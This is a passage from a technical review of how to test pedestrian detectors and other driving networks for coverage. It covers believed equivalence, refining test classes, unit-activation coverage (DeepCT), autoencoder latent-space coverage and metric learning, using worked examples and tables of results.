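In Cityscapes, for example, people checked a sample of 60 labels of each kind and estimated p at 0.55 for "dark skin" and q at 0.95 for "light skin". If a network failed on 6% of pedestrians with dark skin and 1% of the others, the failure rates for the labelled groups would be 3.75% and 1.25%. Putting these two rates into the formula gives back the 6%. The formula assumes that the network fails equally often on correctly and incorrectly labelled people, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. For the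 women in hats, the formula raised the estimate from 38% to 61%. For people in hats without beards, it gave 69% when the true figure was 51%.

The search then produced these results for three networks that detect or outline pedestrians:

| Images | Error rate, all pedestrians | Worst of the five top-ranked subsets | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (road) | 5.7% | sharp image, partly hidden | 22.1% |
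| Cityscapes (road) | 1.5% | adults with dark skin | 10.5% |
| RailSem19 (railway) | 64.4% | young people with dark skin | 100% |

The Cityscapes result is the clearest parallel to the ponchos. Adults with dark skin make up about 9% of the pedestrians examined, and the network's error rate for them is about seven times the average. A tester who drew one pedestrian at random would see a correct result 98.5% of the time. The average may be too favourable, because the images included those the network was trained on. Skin colour may not be the cause of the higher error rate. Many Cityscapes scenes are grey in tone, so low contrast could explain some of the difference, and Gannamaneni and colleagues recommend a separate analysis of causes.

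The other two rows need more caution. It is odd for a detector to do worse on sharp images than on blurred ones. In BDD100k, only 48% of the "sharp" labels and 71% of the "blurred" ones were right, so the formula divides by 0.19, which multiplies any error in the inputs by about five. The label "partly hidden" came with the dataset and is more reliable. For the railway images, the printed difference from the average implies an estimate of about 110%, which the researchers evidently capped at 100%.

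Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds weaknesses only along dimensions that experts have listed. It would miss the weakness involving ponchos unless someone had added "poncho" to the list.

### Believed equivalence

Since a tester can't know that all scenes in a class get the same verdict, Cheng and Yan's believed equivalence requires this only of the tests that exist. In the notation used for partitions, C(d) is the list of values that image d has in all dimensions. Let f be the network and evl the evaluation function. The network demonstrates believed equivalence on a test set if, for any two tests d₁ and d₂ in the set,

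C(d₁) = C(d₂) implies evl(d₁, f(d₁)) = evl(d₂, f(d₂))

The paper's example has nine images and two dimensions, which are day or night and whether there is a vehicle in front. The verdict is "true" if the detector reports a vehicle exactly when there is one. The images form three groups of two and one of three, and believed equivalence requires the verdicts to match within each of the four groups.

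The definition doesn't require the network to be correct. If the network misses the vehicle in every night image, the verdicts are all the same, so the night class is still a believed equivalence class. The property also depends on the evaluation function, since a stricter one may turn one of two passes into a failure, which breaks the equivalence. Cheng and Yan point out that the property is true by construction if the evaluation function returns only the image's labels, regardless of the network's output.

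It can take many tests to discover that a class is mixed. In the poncho example, ten random images from the rainy class all get the same verdict 82% of the time, so after ten tests the rainy scenes would usually still count as a single class.

### Repairing the network or refining the classes

When a new image breaks the equivalence, Cheng and Yan propose either repairing the network, if it is faulty, or refining the classes, if they are too coarse. This choice is less clear for perception. They reserve refinement for networks that work correctly, yet they apply it to the white vehicle in the snow, and few people would say that a detector that misses a vehicle works correctly. Refinement makes the verdicts consistent again by giving the failure a class of its own, in which the network reliably fails. This records where the failure lies, but the developer still has to improve the network or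 exclude such snow from the ODD.

Retraining leaves coverage at 100%, because coverage depends only on the labels, but it changes the weights, which could change any verdict, so the tester has to run the whole suite again. Refinement keeps the earlier verdicts valid but lowers the coverage.

One way to refine the classes is to replace a value, such as "heavy rain", with two new ones and assign each test that had the old value to exactly one of them. The split works only if it separates the new image from every earlier image in its class that has the opposite verdict. Suppose images at 10, 15 and 20 millimetres of rain per hour passed and a new one at 40 fails. Splitting at 30 resolves the conflict, but splitting at 12 does not, because the failed image stays in the same class as the images at 15 and 20.

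The other way is to add a dimension, such as "snow on the road", defined so that it separates the new image from all earlier ones. But this definition only sorts existing tests. To label the next image, the tester has to turn it into a rule, for example by setting a threshold for how much of the road must be white.

### Why refinement reopens the coverage gap

The seven scenes for the detector of cars ahead contain all 69 feasible pairs. Suppose an eighth image has the same labels as the seventh scene (rain, a straight two-lane road, the car in lane 2, an oncoming car and no car ahead), but the rain is much heavier and the detector falsely detects a car ahead. The tester then splits "rainy" into "light rain" and "heavy rain". The three earlier rainy scenes all count as light rain.

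There are now 79 feasible pairs, and the eight images contain 74 of them, or 94%. The five missing pairs combine heavy rain with a curve, a one-lane road, lane 1, a car ahead, and no oncoming car. One more image can show all five and bring coverage back to 100%. Until that image is added, the earlier claim of completeness does not hold, because it referred to a partition the tester has abandoned.

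Counting the combinations that can be missing gives a general limit on the number of new tests. Suppose a suite has full k-way coverage for m dimensions with at most S values each, and there are no constraints. Suppose the tester then adds a "snow" dimension, which only the new image has.

1. Combinations that do not involve the new dimension are still covered.
2. Combinations of "no snow" with k − 1 older values are covered too. Those older values occurred together in some earlier image, and all earlier images count as "no snow".
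3. Only combinations of "snow" with k − 1 older values can be missing. There are C(m, k − 1) ways to choose the older dimensions and at most S^(k−1) ways to fill them.
4. Even if every missing combination takes its own test, C(m, k − 1) · S^(k−1) tests are enough.

Cheng and Yan use S^k, but the factor should be S^(k−1) because "snow" already fills one of the k places. Their limit is valid but S times too high. For pairs (k = 2) with 20 dimensions of three values each (S = 3), their limit is 180 tests, while the count above gives 60.

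The number of tests actually needed is much lower, since one image covers many missing combinations. For pairs, the new image already shows one value of each older dimension, and two more images with snow can show the other two values in all 20 dimensions. For triples, the limit is 190 × 9 = 1,710, but 64 tests are always enough, because the images with snow only need to contain every pair of older values. In general, restoring k-way coverage takes no more tests than covering all (k − 1)-way combinations of the older dimensions.

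If we cut a value such as "heavy rain" in two, each combination that included it already occurred in at least one image, and that image falls on one side of the cut. At most one of the two new versions of the combination can therefore be missing. The limit is no higher than before. It has the same form, with m − 1 in place of m because the dimension being cut is no longer one we choose from.

A single refinement therefore takes little effort. The total effort depends on the number of refinements, and Cheng and Yan's experiments give some idea of that number.

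### Lane keeping and cruise control

Both experiments used small networks that take a few named numbers as input, not images. The functions and data come from public examples by MathWorks, a software company. Each input was one dimension, which started as a single interval covering the input's whole range. Whenever a new test conflicted with an earlier one in the same class, a program split one of the intervals.

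The lane-keeping network has three hidden layers and turns six numbers into a steering angle between −60 and 60 degrees. Its accuracy is 99.8%. The evaluation function sorted the angle into five ranges, from strong left to strong right, so two tests agreed if the network steered in roughly the same way, whether or not that was correct. The last column of the table multiplies the numbers of intervals to give the number of classes:

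| Tests | Lateral velocity | Yaw rate | Lateral deviation | Relative yaw angle | Previous steering angle | Disturbance | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 | 14 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 50,960 |
| 40,000 | 39 | 21 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 6,899,256 |
| 80,000 | 41 | 22 | 18 | 15 | 16 | 3 | 11,689,920 |

Cheng and Yan observe that the number of intervals grows slowly after 40,000 tests, and they attribute this to most new tests agreeing with existing ones. The program made only nine more cuts in the second half of the experiment, but these added 4.8 million classes, because each cut divides an interval for every combination of the other inputs.

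At the end there were about 11.7 million classes and 80,000 tests, so more than 99% of the classes were empty. A test alone in its class can't conflict with another. The slowdown may therefore have happened partly because the classes had become too small for two tests to fall in the same one, so it is weak evidence that the network behaves uniformly within them. It would be more informative to draw several new inputs from each occupied class and count how often their results conflict.

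The intervals are also a poor guide to which inputs affect the network most. The program looked for a cut in lateral velocity first and in the disturbance last. When Cheng and Yan reversed the order, the numbers of intervals after 1,000 tests changed from 28, 14, 13, 5, 2 and 1 to 1, 3, 9, 12, 16 and 3. Lateral velocity had been the most finely divided input, but in the reversed order it was not divided at all.

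The cruise-control network decides how strongly to brake or accelerate, again in five ranges, with an accuracy of 98.0%. Two of its five inputs stayed fixed. The program had split the car's own speed into 221 intervals after 1,000 tests and 307 after 10,000. It was still splitting this input late in the run, adding 15 intervals between the 8,000th and 9,000th tests and two in the last thousand. The distance to the car ahead reached 70 intervals and the relative speed 5. Combining the intervals gives 107,450 classes, of which at least 90% were empty. Cheng and Yan suggest that the car's own speed and the distance influence the decision most. This is plausible, but the program also looked for cuts in these two inputs first.

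### Does refinement ever end?

For a finite set of tests on numerical inputs, refinement must end, at the latest when every test has its own class. In that case the verdicts are consistent, but the classes are useless because each test represents only its own input.

Geometry gives a reason to expect many cuts. Suppose a network brakes whenever the sum of two inputs exceeds 1, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The braking boundary runs diagonally across a square. Cutting each input into n equal intervals divides the square into n² boxes, and the diagonal passes through n of them. The share of boxes containing both braking and non-braking cases is therefore 1/n, which falls from 10% with 10 intervals to 1% with 100 but never reaches zero. A network whose decisions depend on several inputs together, as steering and braking do, will have many such slanted boundaries.

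Cheng and Yan propose three safeguards against classes that hold a single point:

- **Minimum distance.** A cut must stay at least a fixed distance from every test in the class that it divides. If speeds range over 30 metres per second and no interval may be narrower than 0.1, there can be at most 300 intervals. When no permitted cut resolves a conflict, the program gives a warning.
- **Local robustness.** Every input within some distance of the new test must get the same verdict as the new test, and the program looks for the cut that makes this distance as large as possible. For networks with ReLU units and a suitable evaluation function, a solver can find it exactly, but this takes too long for large networks.
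- **Nearest neighbours.** As a cheaper substitute, the program finds the earlier tests closest to the new one, for example three of them. It moves from the new test towards each in small steps until the verdict changes, and uses the shortest of these distances to place the cut.

The nearest-neighbour check covers only a few directions, so the verdict may change at a shorter distance in a direction it does not cover. Setting a minimum distance guarantees that refinement stops, but it may end with a warning that one class still contains scenes with both verdicts.

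Classes of images are harder to refine than classes of numeric inputs. Two different lists of numbers always differ in at least one input, so a fine enough cut can separate them. Two photographs can have the same value in every dimension, down to the exact rain rate, and still get different verdicts, so no cut in those dimensions can separate them. Cutting the range of a single pixel would, but it would produce a class that nobody could describe or photograph again. Local robustness doesn't solve this problem either, since it concerns slightly altered copies of one picture, and a picture of another rainy street differs from the first in nearly every pixel.

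Perception networks also make scattered errors. If a detector fails at random on 1% of the images in a class, 299 images have a 95% chance of containing a failure, and under believed equivalence the tester would then have to refine the class even though no feature of the scenes explains the failure. For images, it makes more sense to refine a class when the failures share a feature more often than chance would explain. Suppose that in the poncho example, three of 149 images fail, and all three are among the seven that show ponchos. If the failures were random, the probability of this would be about 1 in 15,000. Even a tester who had compared a hundred candidate features would have good reason to add "poncho" as a dimension.

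## Deriving the classes from the network or its data

Refining human-defined classes one conflict at a time depends on someone noticing what the failed images have in common. Several research groups have instead taken class boundaries from the network or its training images. This helps a tester if images in the same class are more likely to get the same verdict, and if an engineer can describe any untested class that a program reports and obtain images of it.

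The chance that two random images from a class get different verdicts would be a simple measure of how mixed the class is. If the network fails on a share p of the class, this chance is 2p(1 − p). In the poncho example, the detector misses 2% of the pedestrians in the rainy class, so the chance is 3.9%. Giving ponchos their own class lowers the average chance to 2.4%. Two images of ponchos still get different verdicts 48% of the time, but only 5% of the pedestrians wear one, and the detector finds all the others.

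### Combinations of active units

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, draw the classes inside the network. Their tool, DeepCT, treats each unit in a layer as a dimension with two values: on if its output is above zero, and off otherwise. The tester then counts combinations of units in the same layer instead of combinations of weather and lighting. Their example has four units and four tests:

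| Test | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | off |
| 4 | on | on | on | on |

Units 1 and 3 always switch together, and so do units 2 and 4, so these two pairs each show only two of their four on-off patterns. The other four pairs show all of theirs. "Sparse" coverage is the share of pairs that show every pattern, here 4 of 6, or 67%. "Dense" coverage is the share of all patterns that appear, here 20 of 24, or 83%. Sparse coverage is the "simple" measure of Kuhn and colleagues applied to units, and dense coverage is ordinary 2-way coverage.

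Given a starting image and a missing pattern, DeepCT uses a linear program to look for the smallest change to the pixels that produces the pattern. It works through the network layer by layer. Ma and colleagues tried this on two small networks, with 160 and 316 hidden units, that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. They looked for altered copies of a digit that a network misclassifies, with no pixel changed by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

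The DeepCT evaluation began with 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 1,000 digits, which exposed errors on 266 of the digits in at least one network. DeepCT was then tested on a sample of 50 of the remaining 734 digits and found misclassified copies of all 50 for both networks. The random copies reached sparse coverage of 2.28% and 1.18% on the two networks, while DeepCT reached 93.62% and 97.15% after three layers.

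This does not show that DeepCT found the errors because of its coverage. DeepCT also differs from random testing in using a solver to calculate pixel changes that meet a specific target, and a solver given arbitrary targets might have found as many misclassified copies. The choice of digits also favours DeepCT, because Ma and colleagues had removed every digit on which random testing succeeded.

Network size is another obstacle. The smaller network has 18,112 patterns to cover. Ma and colleagues say ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has nearly 200 layers and 100,000 units. If each layer had 500 units, there would be about 100 million patterns. They call the solver's ability to handle practical networks a big concern, and *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) also describes DeepCT as unproven on large, complex networks.

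The classes are not obviously more uniform either. A quarter of all images may have unit 12 on and unit 40 off, and these images can have little else in common. Images that share the on-off pattern of every unit have much more in common, because a ReLU network computes the same linear function of the pixels for all of them. Their predicted labels can still differ, however, and even the smaller network has so many conceivable patterns that nearly every photograph would be the only one in its class.

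An engineer cannot tell a driver what to film from a combination of unit activations such as "unit 12 on, unit 40 off". *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) replaces single units with features extracted from whole layers. It divides each feature into intervals and checks whether a test set covers the intervals and the assumed dependencies between features. These features come from the network under test, so they may be closer to what its output depends on, but they still have no names.

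### High neuron coverage with missed defects

The simplest measure of this kind, neuron coverage, is the share of units that at least one test activates. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* describes an experiment in which 25 randomly selected MNIST images achieved close to 100% neuron coverage of a digit classifier. A test suite can therefore have almost full coverage and still miss many kinds of incorrect behaviour.

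The percentage also depends on the threshold at which a unit counts as active. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured a 54-layer network at several thresholds. The same test images covered 99.95% of its units at a threshold of 0.3 and 20.36% at a threshold of 0.9.

Tests can also raise coverage with images that the network will never encounter. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) found that invalid inputs increase coverage, and concluded that a test suite with higher coverage is not necessarily better.

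Pairs of units are harder to cover than single units, so 25 images would probably not be enough for DeepCT's measures. But invalid images can produce new pairs too. Wan and Wang cite later work in which higher neuron coverage did not correspond to better defect detection, so they judge a suite by the failures it exposes. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and still list the link between structural coverage and testing goals as an open challenge. Methods that generate tests to raise coverage assume that this link exists.

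### From an autoencoder to a coverage measure

A second approach derives the classes from the images, using the latent space in which an autoencoder represents them in compressed form. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, proposed dividing each latent dimension into sections of equal probability and requiring a test for every combination of sections. They note that nobody can control which human-understandable feature, if any, a latent dimension represents.

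Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, object that some datasets would have about 10⁸¹ complete combinations. They count small combinations instead, as follows:

1. The tester trains a variational autoencoder on the training images of the network under test. Its encoder compresses images and its decoder reconstructs them. Training also pushes each latent dimension towards a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero.
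2. A separate program discards test images that do not resemble the training data.
3. The encoder turns each remaining test image into a list of numbers. The tester ignores "noise dimensions", in which the value hardly changes from image to image.
4. The tester cuts each remaining dimension into intervals of equal probability. For four intervals, the cuts are at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
5. The program excludes combinations that lie too near the centre of the latent space or too far from it. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all points lie in a shell around the centre, so this works like a constraint.
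6. It divides the number of k-way combinations in the tests by the number of feasible ones.

Their example uses dSprites, a dataset of simple black-and-white shapes. The filter discards an entirely black picture, which leaves three test images. Five of the autoencoder's ten latent dimensions are noise, and dividing each of the other five into four intervals gives 20 intervals in total. The three images cover 11 of them, a 1-way coverage of 55%. The decoder then generates two more images from latent vectors chosen to cover the remaining nine.

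Dola and colleagues report that test suites with higher coverage tended to contain more inputs that exposed faults. They also found their measure more sensitive to differences between suites than existing measures based on units. The measure ignores images unlike the training data, so a tester cannot raise coverage with random noise. However, *TEASMA* (2023) points out that the latent representation is usable only for inputs that follow the autoencoder's training distribution. The coverage calculation might therefore leave out images of a first snowfall, which are especially important to test.

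### From a covering array to generated images

A year later, the group used the same latent space to generate tests with a method called CIT4DNN, described in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024). The method starts with a trained autoencoder and usually cuts each latent dimension into 20 intervals of equal probability. A greedy program then builds a covering array, in which each row gives one interval per dimension. For each row, the method picks a random point within those intervals. If the point lies outside the chosen shell, a solver moves it inside while keeping it within the intervals. The decoder then turns the point into an image.

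The tester can choose a shell of ordinary images or one of rare images. The rarest shell in the experiments contains about one in 10,000 points of the latent distribution. For the driving images, an hour of random sampling produced 733 million points but covered only 97% of the triples in this shell. CIT4DNN covered all of them with about 26,000 images in just over five minutes.

The researchers tested two networks on each of five datasets. They counted an image as a fault if the two networks disagreed on it. For the driving images, the networks disagreed if their steering angles had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range.

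| Images | Latent dimensions | Tests, ordinary images | Disagreement, ordinary images | Disagreement, rarest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 9 | 14,658 | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 12 | 17,777 | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN (digits in street scenes) | 30 | 29,702 | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet (airport runways) | 8 | 13,504 | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Udacity (simulated driving) | 23 | 26,028 | 6.0% | 6.0% |

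Rare images caused more disagreement in every dataset except the driving one. Dola and colleagues suggest this might be because the driving suite did not grow as the images became rarer. But the SVHN suite barely grew either, and its faults rose by about a third. The quality of the generated images may also be a reason. By one measure of similarity, only 27% of the real driving images had a generated image close to them, compared with 90% of the runway images.

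Disagreement between the networks is also not the same as failure. The method misses the fault if both networks steer into a kerb, and it may count a false one if the decoder produces a blur that has no correct steering angle. False faults could be more common for rare images, which may explain part of the increase. To test a pedestrian detector properly, someone would still have to draw the correct boxes in the generated images.

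On MNIST, suites of ordinary and rare images together covered combinations of human-defined features, such as brightness and slant, better than an earlier tool built around those features. Covering latent combinations can therefore also produce variety that people recognise. In a separate comparison, one suite covering all triples found 671 faults in MNIST networks, and a second brought the total to 1,339, so covering every triple once had not found all the failures. These totals count images, many of which may share a cause.

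### A latent space models the data

The autoencoder learns only from the images, not from the network under test. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa give the example of three networks trained on images from a car's front camera to predict collisions, steer or detect pedestrians. The networks would learn different representations because each task depends on different features, but their method would assign the images to the same latent classes for all three. Retraining a detector would not change the classes either, even if it then failed in glare instead of fog.

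The latent space may also leave out the feature that matters. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the whole image, and a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high fills only 0.05% of a two-megapixel image. With 23 numbers per image, the encoder is likely to capture the sky, the road and the light before a pedestrian's poncho. Training it on cropped pedestrians would help, but the latent space would then leave out most of the surroundings.

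There is thus no general reason to expect the detector's verdicts to be more uniform within latent classes. Narrower intervals bring the images in a class closer together in the autoencoder's latent space, but two nearby images can still lie on opposite sides of the detector's decision boundary. A tester could check how uniform the verdicts are by generating several images from the same row of a covering array and counting how often their verdicts differ.

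An untested latent class might be defined as "dimension 7 between 0.13 and 0.25, dimension 12 above 1.64". The decoder can generate an example image, in which an engineer may recognise, say, a low sun over a wet road. An engineer who can't tell what the class represents can still use the encoder to search recorded drives for matching images, but can't plan a drive to film it or decide whether it belongs to the ODD.

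Dola, Dwyer and Soffa do not regard this as a defect in a coverage measure, since the measure can count features without interpreting them. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks Using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) recommends using its latent-space search alongside tests designed by experts, because the search may uncover defects that experts would miss. The paper cites object detectors and traffic sign classifiers in autonomous vehicles as motivation.

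### Using the correct answers to reshape the space

Unlike an autoencoder, metric learning uses the correct labels. It transforms the data so that items with the same label lie closer together and items with different labels lie farther apart. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) applies this transformation before calculating set-difference coverage, the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another.

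They used six public datasets, on wine, rice, yeast, cars, breast cancer and a balance scale. All are tables of numbers or categories rather than images. For each dataset, they trained three kinds of classifier and split the test items into those classified correctly and those classified incorrectly. They then calculated how many of the training combinations were missing from each group. They took a larger difference between the groups to mean that coverage predicted errors better.

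The 18 comparisons covered pairs, triples and combinations of four in each of six datasets. Metric learning increased the difference in ten comparisons, made no significant change in five and reduced it in three, all three of them with the rice data. These counts use whichever of three metric-learning methods did best in each comparison, which favours metric learning. The methods also learned from all the data, including the labels of the test items.

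Another problem is that the misclassified group is too small to contain most of the possible pairs. The breast cancer data have ten features, and cutting each into five intervals gives 1,125 possible pairs. A decision tree with 92% accuracy makes about nine mistakes on the 114 test items, and nine items contain at most 405 different pairs. If the training data contained all 1,125, at least 64% would be missing from the misclassified items, even if the errors were random. The larger, correctly classified group could contain far more pairs.

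Cody and Freeman found larger differences for more accurate classifiers, as we would expect from this effect. But metric learning might also increase the difference just by spreading the data over more combinations. Their results make the method worth trying on driving images, but they are weak evidence that its class boundaries separate the inputs a network fails on from the rest.

The new dimensions are easier to interpret than those of an autoencoder if the original features have names. The three methods produce weighted sums of those features, so an axis might combine rain rate and darkness in fixed proportions. A tester with records of both could calculate each image's position on that axis and look for drives to fill any interval that has no images. This advantage disappears if the input is raw pixels.

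### Searching through descriptions

Another option is to search for failures among groups that already have a description. PromptAttack (Metzen et al., 2023) applies combinatorial testing to text prompts for an image generator. Each variable part of the prompt is a dimension, and the words that can fill it are its values.

Suppose a prompt describes a vehicle by type, colour, viewing angle, weather and background, with 4, 5, 3, 4 and 6 choices respectively, giving 1,440 possible prompts. A suite that covers all pairs needs at least 30 prompts, because each of the six backgrounds must occur with each of the five colours. If the tester generates 20 images per prompt, to calculate an error rate for each prompt instead of relying on a single image, 30 prompts require 600 images, compared with 28,800 for all 1,440.

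This shows whether a described class is mixed. If a classifier recognises 19 of 20 red lorries in fog but only 8 of 20 white ones, the engineer knows where to look next and can tell a driver what to film. However, the search can only find groups that the available words describe. Generated images may also not match their prompts, so someone has to check them before attributing a failure to the network, and then confirm the failure with photographs.

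Automatic searches can also start from real driving images, as Gannamaneni and colleagues do for pedestrian detectors. Such a search uses the tested network's errors directly, so it can separate a group on which the network performs poorly from the rest of its class. It also returns a description of the group that an engineer can use. Its results are limited by the quality of the labels and the list of attributes.

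### Combining named and discovered classes

The approaches differ in what they use to draw the boundaries and in how useful an untested class is to an engineer:

| Source of the classes | Are verdicts more uniform? | Can an engineer describe and collect a missing class? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-defined conditions | Not necessarily; a class can hide a weak subgroup | Yes |
| On-off patterns of units | Little reason to expect it for pairs; complete patterns are too numerous | No, but a solver can alter an existing image |
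| Intervals in a latent space | Uncertain, because the classes ignore the tested network | Rarely describe, but can generate examples or search recordings |
| Metric learning | Possibly, since the classes use correct labels | Partly, if the original dimensions have names |
| Described failing groups | Often, if the search separates a weak group from the rest | Yes, if the description is accurate |

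The classes closest to the network's calculations are the hardest to turn into a request for new images. But a tester can combine both kinds by keeping the human-defined dimensions and adding the latent region as another, as Cody and colleagues did in their experiment with rotated digits.

Adding a dimension of 25 latent regions to the ten-dimension pedestrian model would raise the number of tests needed to cover all pairs from 20 to at least 125, because each region would need a test with each of the five street conditions. The tester could avoid these extra tests by leaving the model unchanged and using the regions to choose varied images within each human-defined class. The 299 images of rainy nights could then include different streets, clothes and camera angles. But the calculation behind 299 assumes that images are chosen at random, so the tester should keep the images chosen for variety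 separate from those used to estimate a failure rate.

A discovered group can also become a named dimension. Suppose a tester sorts the pedestrians that a detector missed into groups of similar ones and notices ponchos in one group. The tester should then test this explanation on new images. If only dark ponchos at night cause failures, the problem may be contrast rather than shape. A search through 1,000 harmless groups at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 50 by chance, so a group on which the detector looked weak in the original data may turn out to be ordinary.

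If the explanation holds, the tester adds a poncho dimension, with the values "no" and "yes", to the ten-dimension model. The ten dimensions have 27 values, so this creates 54 new pairs. If the existing images all show people without ponchos and cover every old value, the 27 pairs with a poncho are missing. Five new images can cover them, one for each street condition, because each image also shows a value from every other dimension. The coverage report then lists the weakness under a name that a driver, a simulator operator and an assessor can understand.

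Testers can also use known failures to decide which combinations to test first, without changing the classes. Wan and Wang ranked combinations by the failures of other models, which worked better than covering arrays of the same size. A developer could similarly test a new detector first on the conditions in which its predecessors failed, then complete the covering array to look for weaknesses that the predecessors did not have.
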